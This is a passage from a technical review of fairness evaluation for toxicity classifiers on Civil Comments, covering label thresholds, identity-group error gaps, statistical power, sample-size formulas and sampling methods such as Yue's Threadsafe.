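The argument for taking the gap seriously is that it affects whose comments are wrongly removed. Suppose a site tells its users that it removes a comment only if most readers would object, and it tests its classifier against a threshold of three votes out of four. Out of every 1,000 comments about group A, the classifier removes 68 that the site's rule allows, compared with 39 for group B. Someone who writes about group A faces a greater risk of wrongful removal, and discussion of the group loses more legitimate comments. Disputed comments about other groups are equally likely to be removed, but that does little to offset this harm because there are fewer of them.

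Koh and colleagues score toxic and non-toxic comments separately for a similar reason. A classifier could have equal overall accuracy on two groups but flag one group's harmless comments more often and miss the other group's toxic comments more often. They consider such a classifier biased because of what it does in use, whatever caused the difference.

The artefact argument also treats two comments as alike if equally many raters objected to them, which assumes that an objection means the same thing for comments about either group. Most of Goyal and colleagues' control raters called the comment about fearing for gay relatives toxic, but they may have been reacting only to its subject. If that happens often, some of the "borderline" comments about group A are harmless and drew objections only because they mention group A. A classifier trained on these votes will copy the raters' reaction,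 yet it will look fair because it treats comments with equal votes equally.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this limit to their argument. They call the problem label bias and give the example of arrests for minor drug crimes, which police make at different rates for Black and white people who commit the same offence. They also assume that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, and allow that different thresholds may be justified when the harm differs. Wrongly removing a comment about a small group may do more damage than removing one about a large group, if few other people are writing about the small group.

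The disagreement is mostly about whether the votes can be trusted and whether fairness concerns the standard a classifier applies or the losses that result. The false-positive gap measures those losses reasonably well if the label threshold matches the rule a site enforces. It is a poor test for a double standard, because a classifier that applies a single standard can still have a large gap.

### Comparing comments with equal votes

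Comparing how often the classifier flags each group's comments, among comments with the same number of toxic votes, can reveal a double standard. In the example, the rates are equal at every number of votes. If the classifier instead flagged 6% of the comments about group A with no toxic votes and 2% of those about group B, this comparison would show a difference of 4 points. The ordinary false-positive gap would be 4.0 points with a threshold of one vote, 4.5 with two and 6.6 with three, but none of these figures would show how much of the gap came from the double standard and how much from the mix of comments.

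Four votes are too few to reliably separate harmless comments from mildly objectionable ones. A comment that 30% of the rater pool would object to has a 24% chance of getting no toxic votes from four raters. If group A has more comments of this kind, its comments with no toxic votes are on average a little more objectionable than group B's. A classifier that detects this difference would flag them more often, and we would mistake its accuracy for bias.

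Yue avoided most of this problem in a related comparison by using only comments with at least 20 raters. Yue tested whether a labeller that flags a comment is also more likely to flag its replies, comparing replies with exactly the same votes. Single raters were no more likely to do so (a ratio of 1.00), while Claude Haiku was 1.11 times as likely and the classifiers were between 1.01 and 1.45 times as likely. All of the classifiers therefore reacted to something besides how toxic the raters found the reply. The same test would work for identity groups if the group replaced the flag on the earlier comment, although few Civil Comments have that many raters.

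### Experiments with other labels

No published study appears to have taken a fixed toxicity classifier, relabelled the comments at several thresholds and measured the gaps between identity groups at each one. Singer et al., Lazier et al. and Pandya et al. all changed the rule for combining votes, but none moved the threshold step by step. The closest experiment on group gaps concerns income.

*Retiring Adult* (2021) examines a benchmark called Adult, in which a classifier uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, a fairly arbitrary cutoff. The researchers rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes, varied the cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000, and trained a new classifier each time. Accuracy and the differences between groups, both in the share predicted to earn more and in the true-positive rate, varied substantially with the cutoff. They also tested three kinds of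 methods for reducing these differences, and how well each worked depended on the cutoff. A method that looks best at $50,000 may therefore do so partly because of that cutoff.

Because the researchers retrained the classifier at every cutoff, the variation comes partly from the new test labels, as in the four-rater example, and partly from classifiers that had learned to predict something else. The experiment is a good model for a developer who is still choosing training labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the test labels on a finished classifier's measured bias. Also, an income just above $50,000 is a fact, whereas a fifth rater's vote could easily move a comment across the threshold.

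Researchers have tested toxicity classifiers against different labels, but have not compared the results across identity groups. In *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018) used about 160,000 Wikipedia comments with ten ratings each. They trained a simple classifier on majority labels and tested it on a sample with similar numbers of disputed and undisputed comments. Its predictions matched the majority label 76% of the time and individual votes 70% of the time. Training on individual votes raised both figures by only one percentage point.

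Most of that six-point difference would arise with any classifier that gives one answer per comment, because one answer can't match every rater when raters disagree. The more interesting result is that the classifier was least accurate for raters who often disagreed with the majority. After the researchers removed 50 likely spammers, only 0.09% of the remaining raters always agreed with the majority.

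*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) found that the way raters are grouped can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. The first was trained on majority labels, and the second on individual votes and the raters' age, gender and education. The first classifier's accuracy varied more across groups when the researchers grouped raters by how often they disagreed with the majority, but the second's varied more when they grouped raters by age, gender and education. The demographic grouping is less reliable because only 30 raters were over 60, compared with 1,862 aged 18 to 30.

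*Retiring Adult* gives no reason to expect a classifier to be fair at every label threshold, and a theorem about faulty labels also suggests that it wouldn't be. The theorem, from *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), covers labels whose error rates differ between groups for both positives and negatives. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the faulty labels can't also satisfy it on the correct ones, unless its decisions are no better than random. The theorem doesn't apply directly to moving a threshold, because that changes only the labels of borderline comments, which is not the same as adding errors.

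However, the four-rater example can produce the same result. Suppose a developer reduces the share of no-vote comments about group A that the classifier flags from 2% to 0.74%, and changes nothing else. With a threshold of two votes (0.5), both groups have a false-positive rate of 2.8% and a true-positive rate of 55.8%, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds. With a threshold of one vote, it favours group A by 1.3 points, and with a threshold of three, it is 2.5 points worse for group A. The developer has met equalized odds at 0.5 only by flagging fewer of the comments about group A that no rater considered toxic, which does not help people who write disputed comments.

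### Toxic replies to toxic comments

Yue moved the label threshold for a different statistic, a ratio that compares replies to toxic comments with replies to non-toxic ones. Using all the raters' votes instead of one rater's raises this ratio from 1.63 to 2.39. Moving the threshold changes it even more, based on about 980,000 comment-reply pairs.

| How the labels were made | How many times as likely a toxic reply is after a toxic comment |
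|---|---|
| One rater | 1.63 |
| Majority of three raters | 2.10 |
| All raters, threshold 0.3 | 1.96 |
| All raters, threshold 0.5 | 2.39 |
| All raters, threshold 0.8 | 3.72 |
| Infinitely many raters (estimated), threshold 0.5 | 2.82 |

The number of raters matters because a single rater makes many mistakes, and random mistakes blur the difference between the two kinds of replies. The threshold matters for a different reason, and changing it would raise the ratio even if every toxic comment had the same effect. The rise to 3.72 therefore doesn't show that severe abuse is more contagious than mild abuse.

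Suppose the toxicity of replies follows a bell curve, and a toxic comment shifts the whole curve up by 0.4 standard deviations. With the toxicity threshold one standard deviation above the unshifted average, the share of replies labeled toxic rises from 15.9% to 27.4%, a factor of 1.7. With the threshold at two standard deviations, the share rises from 2.3% to 5.5%, a factor of 2.4. The same shift therefore produces a larger ratio at the stricter threshold but a smaller increase, 3.2 percentage points instead of 11.6. Ratios between identity groups' toxic shares will tend to behave the same way, so a stricter threshold can make a group look relatively more abused while the difference in percentage points shrinks.

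Yue's results also include a real case in which the classifiers stay fixed and the labels change. Seven classifiers, each set to flag as many comments as the raters' majority did, produced ratios between 2.47 and 2.85. The majority labels gave 2.39, so all seven overestimated how often toxicity follows toxicity, by 3% to 19%. But when Yue raised the raters' threshold to 0.6, the ratio from the human labels rose to about 2.7, and the same classifiers were between 10% too low and 4% too high. A researcher would therefore report a consistent bias at a threshold of 0.5 but almost none at 0.6.

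Other conclusions are less sensitive to the threshold. Yue also studied whether toxicity increases deeper in a thread of replies. At every threshold from 0.3 to 0.8, the toxic share according to the human labels fell slightly with depth, while two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, were biased towards a rise. The bias ranged from 0.13 to 0.51 percentage points per level of replies for Haiku and from 0.11 to 0.78 for Sonnet. At each threshold, Yue had the models flag as many comments as the raters' labels did, so in this test the models' decisions changed along with the labels. The direction of the bias was still the same at every threshold, which makes it much more credible than a result at 0.5 alone.

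### Reporting more than one threshold

*CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find problems in image datasets, already includes a check of how much its results depend on the label threshold. It combines people's judgements of each image into a score and counts the image as mislabelled if the score passes the threshold. Resampling the three experts used to set the threshold gave an uncertainty range of about 0.51 to 0.77. Across that range, the number of mislabelled images varied from roughly 5,300 to 6,500, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same, so users can rely on the ranking without agreeing on the exact threshold. Civil Comments is more sensitive to the threshold, since in Yue's data the toxic share almost doubles when the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

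The label threshold is only one of several choices that affect a measured gap. Assigning comments to identity groups also requires a threshold, and whoever uses the classifier must choose a decision threshold. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis for every plausible combination of choices and reports all the results. Four label thresholds, three identity thresholds and three decision thresholds would give 36 versions of each gap. If nearly all had the same sign, the conclusion would not depend on the choice of settings. The analysis also guards against fairness hacking, in which a developer tries many settings and publishes only the most flattering result.

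Because the Civil Comments vote fractions are public, anyone with a classifier's scores can recalculate the gaps at another threshold without collecting new votes or training anything. It would make sense to use thresholds that require different numbers of votes when a comment has four raters, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and to report the number of positives next to every rate. That number falls quickly as the threshold rises. In the example, 1,000 comments about group B include 120 positives with a threshold of one vote, 60 with two, 30 with three and 10 with four.

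## How few toxic comments limit what a fairness test can detect

If a test set has only ten toxic comments about a group, one more miss lowers the measured true-positive rate by 10 percentage points. The result then depends heavily on which ten comments were included, and a gap between two groups may be due to chance. The number of toxic comments mainly determines how large a gap must be before chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

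### Standard error, significance and power

Think of a test set as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar comments. If a classifier catches a share r of all toxic comments about a group, the rate measured on m of them will typically be off by about one standard error:

√(r(1 − r) / m)

For a true-positive rate of 72%, the standard error is 14 percentage points with 10 toxic comments, 4 points with 120 and 1.3 points with 1,270. Halving the error takes four times as many toxic comments. About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which is the usual margin of error.

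A gap between two rates includes the errors of both. If the groups share no comments, its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors. Researchers usually call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, because chance would produce a gap that large 5% of the time if the true rates were equal.

Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a significant gap when a gap of a given size exists. If the true gap is exactly at the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap exceeds the threshold half the time, so the power is 50%. For the conventional target of 80% power, the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors. That is 0.84 above the threshold, because in a normal distribution 80% of measured gaps are higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below the true gap.

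### Why the variance is divided by the base rate

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, work out how many examples a test needs, counting all of a group's examples and not only the positives. If n comments mention a group and a share π of them is toxic, about πn comments determine the true-positive rate. The variance of the measured rate, which is the square of its standard error, is then r(1 − r)/(πn). The variance per comment is therefore

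σ² = r(1 − r) / π

This shortcut treats the number of toxic comments as fixed, but it varies from sample to sample. A derivation that allows for this variation gives the same result. Let y be 1 for a toxic comment and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 otherwise. In a large sample, the error of the measured rate is approximately the average of y(ŷ − r)/π over all n comments. This term is zero for non-toxic comments. For toxic comments, which make up a share π of the sample, it has variance r(1 − r)/π². The average variance per comment is therefore π × r(1 − r)/π² = r(1 − r)/π.

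For the false-positive rate, the divisor is 1 − π. At a base rate of 8%, dividing by π multiplies the variance by 12.5, while dividing by 1 − π multiplies it by only 1.09.

The choice of measure affects the required sample size less when positives are common. In an example with income data, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to test for a gap in true-positive rates as for a gap in the share of positive predictions. With a base rate of 8%, a true-positive rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 12%, the first test needs a sample 18 times as large as the second.

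### How many comments a test needs

Requiring the true gap to be 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of comments gives the formula in Singh and colleagues:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)) / (τ − U)²

Here n is the total number of comments in both groups, p₁ is the share from group 1, τ is the true gap, and U is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, often zero.

Suppose two equally large groups have true-positive rates near 72% and base rates of 8%, and the true gap between their true-positive rates is 5 points. In each group, σ² is 0.72 × 0.28 / 0.08, or 2.52. The formula gives a required sample of about 31,600 comments, or 15,800 per group, with about 1,270 toxic comments in each group. Detecting a 5-point gap in false-positive rates near 12% requires only about 720 comments per group.

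| True gap | Toxic comments per group, true-positive rates near 72% | Comments per group at an 8% base rate | Comments per group at a 28% base rate | Comments per group for false-positive rates near 12%, 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 320 | 4,000 | 1,100 | 180 |
| 5 points | 1,270 | 15,800 | 4,500 | 720 |
| 2.5 points | 5,060 | 63,300 | 18,100 | 2,900 |

A test that tolerates a small gap needs more toxic comments to detect a larger one. If an auditor accepts gaps of up to 2 points, the test has to distinguish a true gap of 5 points from a gap of 2 points, rather than from zero, which takes about 3,500 toxic comments per group.

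Singh and colleagues describe a one-sided test, which looks for a disadvantage to one particular group, but they use 1.96, the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level. With the one-sided value of 1.645, about 1,000 toxic comments per group would be enough.

Finding no significant gap does not show that the classifier is fair, because the test may have lacked the power to detect one. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might assume the model is unfair until the data rule that out. If the true gap is zero, the company would need about 1,380 toxic comments per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points in either direction.

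### What the WILDS test set can detect

The WILDS version of Civil Comments has 133,782 test comments, but far fewer toxic comments about each identity. The table adds margins of error (1.96 standard errors) to the rates from the previous section.

| Comments that mention | Toxic | Non-toxic | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 2,246 | 5,723 | 78.8% ± 1.7 | 26.6% ± 1.1 |
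| Women | 2,270 | 14,179 | 73.7% ± 1.8 | 10.0% ± 0.5 |
| Men | 2,203 | 12,092 | 75.1% ± 1.8 | 11.6% ± 0.6 |
| Muslims | 1,627 | 5,355 | 72.1% ± 2.2 | 19.3% ± 1.1 |
| Black people | 1,537 | 3,335 | 79.6% ± 2.0 | 27.8% ± 1.5 |
| Christians | 1,260 | 12,101 | 69.2% ± 2.6 | 7.4% ± 0.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 1,216 | 3,210 | 73.7% ± 2.5 | 24.0% ± 1.5 |
| Other religions | 520 | 2,980 | 72.0% ± 3.9 | 12.6% ± 1.2 |

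These margins assume correct labels, and they would be wider if they included the variation from retraining the classifier. A worst-group score is the minimum of several rates, so the noise in all of them affects it. AUC is also noisy when there are few positives.

A test comparing comments about Christians with comments about other religions has 80% power only if the true-positive rates differ by at least 6.6 points. For false-positive rates, a difference of 1.8 points is enough. The test can therefore detect much smaller gaps in how often a classifier wrongly flags non-toxic comments than in how often it misses toxic ones. Adding more comments about Christians would help only a little, because even if the true-positive rate for comments about Christians were known exactly, the 520 toxic comments about other religions would limit the test to detecting gaps of about 5.5 points or more.

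Low power also exaggerates the gaps that a test does find. The measured true-positive gap between these two groups is 2.8 points. If that is also the true gap, a new test set of the same size would show a significant difference only about 22% of the time. The gap measured on the new set would have to exceed 4.6 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would exaggerate the true gap by at least 60%.

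Estimates are less precise for narrower groups. Borkan and colleagues counted about 290 toxic comments that mention heterosexuality in the whole dataset. A test set with 30% of the data, about the share used in WILDS, would contain roughly 87 of them, so the margin of error would be 9 points either way.

The groups in the table overlap, whereas Singh and colleagues assume separate groups. Shared comments make a gap less noisy than their formula implies, because a chance hit or miss on a shared comment moves both rates in the same direction, but they also shrink the gap. Suppose 1,000 toxic comments mention both Black and white people, and the classifier catches 75% of them. If it catches 80% of the toxic comments that mention only Black people and 70% of those that mention only white people, the gap between the two rows is 4.5 points instead of 10. Leaving out the shared comments restores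 the 10-point gap but leaves fewer positives for estimating it.

Comments under the same article aren't fully independent either. If forty people repeat one insult, a classifier will probably catch all forty or none, so their comments provide less evidence than forty unrelated ones. Yue allowed for this by resampling whole articles instead of single comments to calculate margins of error.

### More positives, or a stricter meaning of toxic

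Researchers with too few toxic comments can get more by lowering the label threshold. The next table applies the sample-size formula to group B from the four-rater example in the previous section, where the true-positive rate rises with the threshold. It assumes the comparison group has similar rates and the same number of comments.

| Votes needed for a toxic label | Toxic comments among 10,000 | Power to detect a 5-point true-positive gap | Comments per group for 80% power |
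|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 73% | 12,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 41% | 25,800 |
| 3 | 300 | 27% | 42,500 |
| 4 | 100 | 17% | 80,100 |

The variance r(1 − r) falls as the true-positive rate r approaches 100%, so a test with a strict threshold needs fewer toxic comments for the same precision. But the strict threshold leaves so few toxic comments that the test still loses power.

Yue's figures for the toxic share of all comments at different thresholds allow a rough estimate for the WILDS groups. If toxic comments about other religions followed the same pattern, their number would rise from 520 at the usual threshold of 0.5 to about 980 at 0.3, and fall to about 340 at 0.6. If the true-positive rate stayed at 72%, its margin of error would be 2.8 points at 0.3 and 4.8 points at 0.6.

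The threshold that gives the most power may not suit the researcher's question. With a threshold of one vote, the test measures how often the classifier catches comments that at least one rater marked as toxic. A researcher interested in severe abuse needs a high threshold, and therefore a much larger dataset. If a gap is significant at 0.5 but not at 0.75, it may be equally large at both thresholds, with too few positives at 0.75 to confirm it.

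### Bernstein bounds

The standard formulas assume that measured rates follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true and can be badly wrong in small samples. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) proposes a more cautious interval, Bernstein-bounded unfairness, based on Bernstein's inequality. This inequality holds at any sample size and limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value.

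Each example contributes its cost, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision, divided by its group's share of the sample. Contributions from one group count as positive and those from the other as negative, so their average is the gap. For n examples, the probability that the measured gap is wrong by more than t is at most

2 · exp(−nt² / (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)))

C is the largest possible cost, γ is the smaller group's share of the examples, and σ² is the variance of the contributions. For true-positive rates, only toxic comments count as examples. WILDS has 1,780 toxic comments about Christians and other religions. With a true-positive rate of 72%, the formula gives a margin of 7.7 points for the gap, while the standard method gives 4.6.

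Ethayarajh tested the intervals on sentence pairs from ten genres of text, where the true differences in rater disagreement were known. Even with samples of 100 pairs, every 95% interval contained the true difference. The intervals were therefore reliable but wider than necessary, since a 95% interval only needs to contain the true difference 95% of the time.

The paper's best-known result concerns WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for testing whether programs that link pronouns to people rely on gender stereotypes. Ethayarajh calculates that WinoBias would need 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as it has, to establish a 5-point difference in accuracy with 95% confidence. But the calculation assumes the largest possible variance, which would occur only if the program got practically every sentence wrong. With an error rate of 20%, the same formula gives about 2,450 sentences, so WinoBias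 would be large enough.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the measured gap will equal the true gap. It gives the number of sentences at which a measured gap of 5 points is significant. If the true gap is 5 points, about half of all samples will show a smaller gap, so a dataset of exactly that size has only about 50% power to detect it.

### Tests that adapt to the size of a group

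Fairness audits often skip significance tests and flag any gap that exceeds a fixed size, such as 10 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on data about criminal defendants and incomes, a 10-point rule flagged small groups whose gaps could easily be due to chance and missed smaller but significant gaps in large groups. For one small group, the verdict changed in about half of 20 random splits of the data.

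Their alternative compares a group with everyone else. Ferrara and colleagues designed it mainly for gaps in the share of positive predictions, but it also works for true-positive rates. It starts by counting the positive and negative predictions in the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the standard test based on the bell curve. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test:

1. Add 1 to each of the four counts, which amounts to treating all combinations of the four shares as equally likely beforehand.
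2. Use these counts to draw many plausible sets of true shares, and calculate the gap for each set.
3. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps. The gap is significant if the range excludes zero.

Suppose a test set has only eight toxic comments about a group, and a classifier catches all eight, and 72% of those about other groups. The standard formula gives the group's rate an error of zero, because r(1 − r) is zero when r is 100%, so the 28-point gap looks certain. But the Bayesian range for the group's rate is 66% to 99.7%, which includes 72%, so the gap is not significant.

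Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues call this the resolution limit. If a classifier makes an unfavourable decision about 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can detect a disadvantage, even if every member gets the unfavourable decision. By the same calculation, if the true-positive rate is 72% elsewhere, a group needs at least 11 toxic comments before catching all of them counts as significantly better. That is the minimum for detecting the most extreme advantage, whereas detecting a 5-point gap takes 1,270.

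The Bayesian test is less cautious about finding that a group's rate is higher than the overall rate, because adding 1 to each count pulls the rates of very small groups towards 50%. If a classifier flags 10% of all comments, a group with a single comment has a significantly higher rate if that comment is flagged, although this happens by chance 10% of the time. A prior based on the overall flag rate would reduce the problem, and Ferrara and colleagues let users choose one.

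A significance test measures the strength of the evidence for a gap between groups, which is easy to confuse with the size of the gap. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited simulated medical models for 16 diseases, dividing patients in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance, and counted how often each division produced a significant gap. The rank correlation between this count and the average size of the gap was 0.56, but it rose to 0.78 when each gap was measured relative to the smallest one the test could reliably detect. Which gaps are significant therefore depends partly on which groups have enough data. The data are synthetic, but in toxicity benchmarks too, the number of positives in the smaller group limits which gaps a test can detect.

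### Combinations of identities

Testing intersectional groups, such as comments that mention both Muslims and women, can reveal problems that don't appear for either identity alone, but these groups are much smaller. If a tenth of the 1,627 toxic comments about Muslims in WILDS also mention women, the true-positive rate for the combination has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points.

The number of comparisons grows at the same time. Eight identities form 28 pairs and 56 combinations of three. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, testing all 28 pairs would produce 1.4 false alarms on average even if there were no gaps. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 28 tests, this raises the number of toxic comments needed to detect a 5-point gap from about 1,270 to 2,540 per group. Less strict corrections, such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that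 Roy and colleagues used, limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

Small groups also cause problems in training, because some methods penalise a model for gaps between groups even when those gaps exist only by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) presents a method called SAFER that mostly ignores gaps too small to be statistically significant. At each training step, it estimates every group's gap and the standard error of that gap, then penalises only the part of the gap above a margin of 1.96 standard errors. If the gap is 10 points and the margin is 7, the penalty applies to about 3 points. If the margin is 12, the penalty almost disappears. SAFER also applies a weak penalty to all gaps, because the main penalty fades as gaps approach the margin.

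The researchers tested SAFER on five datasets about income, crime, credit and health insurance. In the income data, a training set of 4,522 people had 228 groups, with about 20 members and five positives each. In the smallest dataset, on German loan applicants, almost no gap was significant. SAFER kept the model's log loss, a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are, at about 0.53 up to a fairly strong penalty. Without the significance threshold, the penalty also applied to gaps that were probably noise, which raised the log loss to 0.69, no better than predicting 50% for everyone.

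The main comparison favours SAFER, however, because its fairness measure is nearly the same as the one SAFER uses, counting only the statistically significant part of each gap. A real gap in a small group adds nothing to the unfairness score, and SAFER does little to correct it. Suppose a toxicity classifier's miss rate is 20 percentage points higher for abuse aimed at one group, but the training data contain only 15 toxic comments about that group. The margin of error is about 23 points, which is larger than the gap, so the main penalty is close to zero. The paper acknowledges that real gaps in small groups can go uncorrected. SAFER has been tested there only on tables of personal data, so its performance on text is unknown.

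### Merging groups and choosing whom to sample

The easiest way to get more positives is to merge groups, as WILDS does with the categories "LGBTQ" and "other religions", but merging hides differences inside the new group. Borkan and colleagues' dataset has about 3,100 toxic comments that mention homosexuality and 530 that mention transgender people. If a classifier caught 74% of the first set and 60% of the second, its rate for both together would be 72% (ignoring overlap). A comparison with other groups at 72% would show no gap, even though the classifier would miss 40% of the toxic comments that mention transgender people. Merging is safest when there is good reason to expect similar errors in both groups, but researchers are often running the test to find out whether the errors are similar.

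Someone collecting new ratings can also choose how many comments to take from each group. Singh and colleagues show that the total is smallest when each group's share is proportional to σ, the square root of its variance per comment. Suppose one group has a base rate of 28% and another 8%, both with true-positive rates near 72%. The group with the lower base rate should supply 65% of the comments. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 18,600 comments with this allocation and 20,300 with equal numbers, so the allocation reduces the total by only 8%.

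The best allocation also depends on the measure. If the false-positive rates in these groups are 20% and 5%, only about a third of the comments in a test for that gap should come from the group with the lower base rate. A single dataset used for both tests has to compromise between their best allocations. The rates are unknown before the data are collected, so Singh and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier audits or a small pilot study.

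### Enriched samples and templates

Showing raters a higher share of toxic comments can reduce the amount of labelling much more. In a sample where 40% of comments are toxic, about 3,200 comments per group would contain the 1,270 positives needed to detect a 5-point gap, instead of 15,800. Researchers often create such samples by searching for offensive words or picking comments that a classifier scores highly. Two of the datasets Yue used consist of conversations found by searching for hate keywords on Reddit and Gab, a social network. Raters labelled 24% of the Reddit comments and 43% of the Gab comments as hate speech.

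The toxic comments in an enriched sample may be easier to detect than toxic comments in general. Suppose the classifier being tested flags 720 of 1,000 toxic comments, and a similar classifier selects the sample. If the sample includes 90% of the toxic comments that the tested classifier flags but only 30% of those it misses, the measured true-positive rate is 89% instead of 72%. Selecting comments by keyword causes a similar problem because it misses abuse that contains no offensive words. If such abuse is more common for one group than another, the selection can create or hide a gap between them.

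Researchers can balance a labelled dataset by discarding non-toxic comments at random until half of the sample is toxic. This leaves the toxic comments unchanged, so the true-positive rate and its margin of error stay the same. But it raises precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic. With a true-positive rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 12%, precision rises from 34% when 8% of comments are toxic to 86% when half are.

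Templates avoid the shortage and allow a more sensitive comparison, because the same sentence can mention different groups. Suppose changing only the identity changes a classifier's decision in 7% of sentence pairs. In 6% of pairs it misses only the sentence about group A, and in 1% it misses only the sentence about group B. The gap is 5 percentage points, and about 220 pairs are enough to detect it with 80% power. Separate samples of real comments would need 1,270 per group, because much of the variation in results comes from how hard the individual comments are to classify.

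The 220 pairs must come from sufficiently different templates, however, because inserting twenty insults into the same sentence does not produce twenty independent tests. Template tests also measure only how a classifier handles template-like sentences, most of which are easy to classify. All three classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained did better on template sentences than on real comments.

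Editing real comments is a compromise that keeps their wording and still produces matched pairs. But the edit can change the correct label, because an insult may be more hurtful to one group than to another. Yue's experiment with replacing "you" has a similar limitation, since it used the raters' labels for the original comments to evaluate the rewritten ones.

### Sampling with known probabilities

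An enriched sample can still give an unbiased result if the researcher knows each comment's probability of being selected and weights the comment by one divided by that probability. In the earlier example, the sample contains 648 toxic comments that the classifier flags and 84 that it misses. Dividing these counts by their selection probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, gives 720 and 280, which restores the true rate of 72%. This works only if every comment has some chance of selection, so it cannot correct a keyword search that excludes all comments without the keywords.

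How much this saves depends on how easily one can find the toxic comments that the tested classifier misses. With a base rate of 8% and true- and false-positive rates of 72% and 12%, missed toxic comments make up only 2.7% of unflagged comments. If raters judge flagged and unflagged comments in the best proportion, about 14,000 comments give the same precision as 15,800 random ones. If a second classifier can pick out a tenth of the unflagged comments that contains 70% of the missed toxic ones, about 9,200 comments are enough, given the best proportions of flagged, picked-out and remaining comments.

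Yue developed a more elaborate version called Threadsafe. It estimates patterns in conversations, such as whether toxicity increases deeper in a thread, from a limited number of human labels:

1. Score all comments with the language model under study and several cheaper classifiers.
2. Spend 10% of the budget on human labels for a pilot sample.
3. Use these to train a model that predicts each comment's human label.
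4. Buy the remaining labels in four rounds, favouring comments that could change the result most and whose labels are hardest to predict. Every comment keeps some chance of selection. After each round, train the prediction model again.
5. Add up the predictions for all comments, then correct the total using the labelled ones.

If a comment has weight b in the total, predicted probability p, human label Z and selection probability π, the estimate is

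Σ b · p + Σ b · (Z − p) / π

The first sum covers all comments, and the second covers only those selected in the four rounds. For the pilot comments, the estimate uses the human labels directly. The correction cancels the prediction errors on average, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Yue tested the method on fully labelled datasets by hiding the labels and then revealing some of them, 500 times for each combination of label count, dataset and classifier. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time. With 250 labels, the method's intervals did almost as well, while those from PPI++, which corrects predictions using a simple random sample, contained the true value as little as 55% of the time for some combinations. For conversation patterns other than toxic replies to toxic comments, the method's intervals were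 about half as wide as those from human labels of random comments alone. Halving an interval's width usually takes four times as many labels, so the method needs roughly a quarter as many.

A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's finding that toxicity rises by 0.93 points with each level of replies. The human labels show a fall of 0.12 points per level, which even 8,000 labels were too few to distinguish from no change. Measuring how often toxic comments receive toxic replies took more labels because raters have to judge both comments in a pair. Detecting a classifier's error in that measure required at least 8,000 labels in most cases.

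Yue did not test gaps between identity groups. In principle the method could estimate them, because a true-positive rate is the total number of toxic comments the classifier flags divided by the total number of toxic comments, and the classifier's decisions are known for every comment. The savings could be smaller than for conversation patterns, where a few comments strongly influence the result and Threadsafe can concentrate on them. For a true-positive rate, all toxic comments about a group count equally, and the ones the classifier misses are still hard to find.

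The method also needs raters for new labels, and its precision depends on how many rate each comment. In Yue's simulations, taking one new vote per comment made the intervals 1.53 times as wide as using the existing majority labels, and taking the majority of three new votes made them 1.16 times as wide. For the same total number of votes, getting one vote each on three times as many comments would probably give narrower intervals than getting three votes per comment. But the result would then describe individual votes instead of majority labels, which can change the result considerably, as it did for Yue's ratio for toxic replies.

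Yue warns that enriched and weighted samples also concentrate raters' exposure to abuse. Finding 1,270 toxic comments takes 15,800 ratings when 8% of comments are toxic and about 3,200 when 40% are. In the second case, raters read the same amount of abuse with far fewer harmless comments in between.

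## Worst-group accuracy and AUC measures when positives are rare

With eight identities, each classifier has eight true-positive rates and eight false-positive rates. It is awkward to rank classifiers by so many numbers, so benchmark makers condense them into a score. Koh and colleagues chose worst-group accuracy for WILDS. Borkan and colleagues had earlier proposed a set of measures based on AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one. Both approaches work well when groups have different base rates, but a shortage of toxic comments affects both.

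### The sixteen groups in WILDS

For each identity, WILDS puts the toxic comments that mention it in one group and the non-toxic ones in another. Accuracy on a toxic group is a true-positive rate, and accuracy on a non-toxic group is 100% minus a false-positive rate. The score is the lowest of the 16:

worst-group accuracy = min over identities g of min(TPR_g, 1 − FPR_g)

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses this definition. The groups overlap, and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to no group. The group sizes add up to 71,854, so at least 46% of the 133,782 test comments have no effect on the score.

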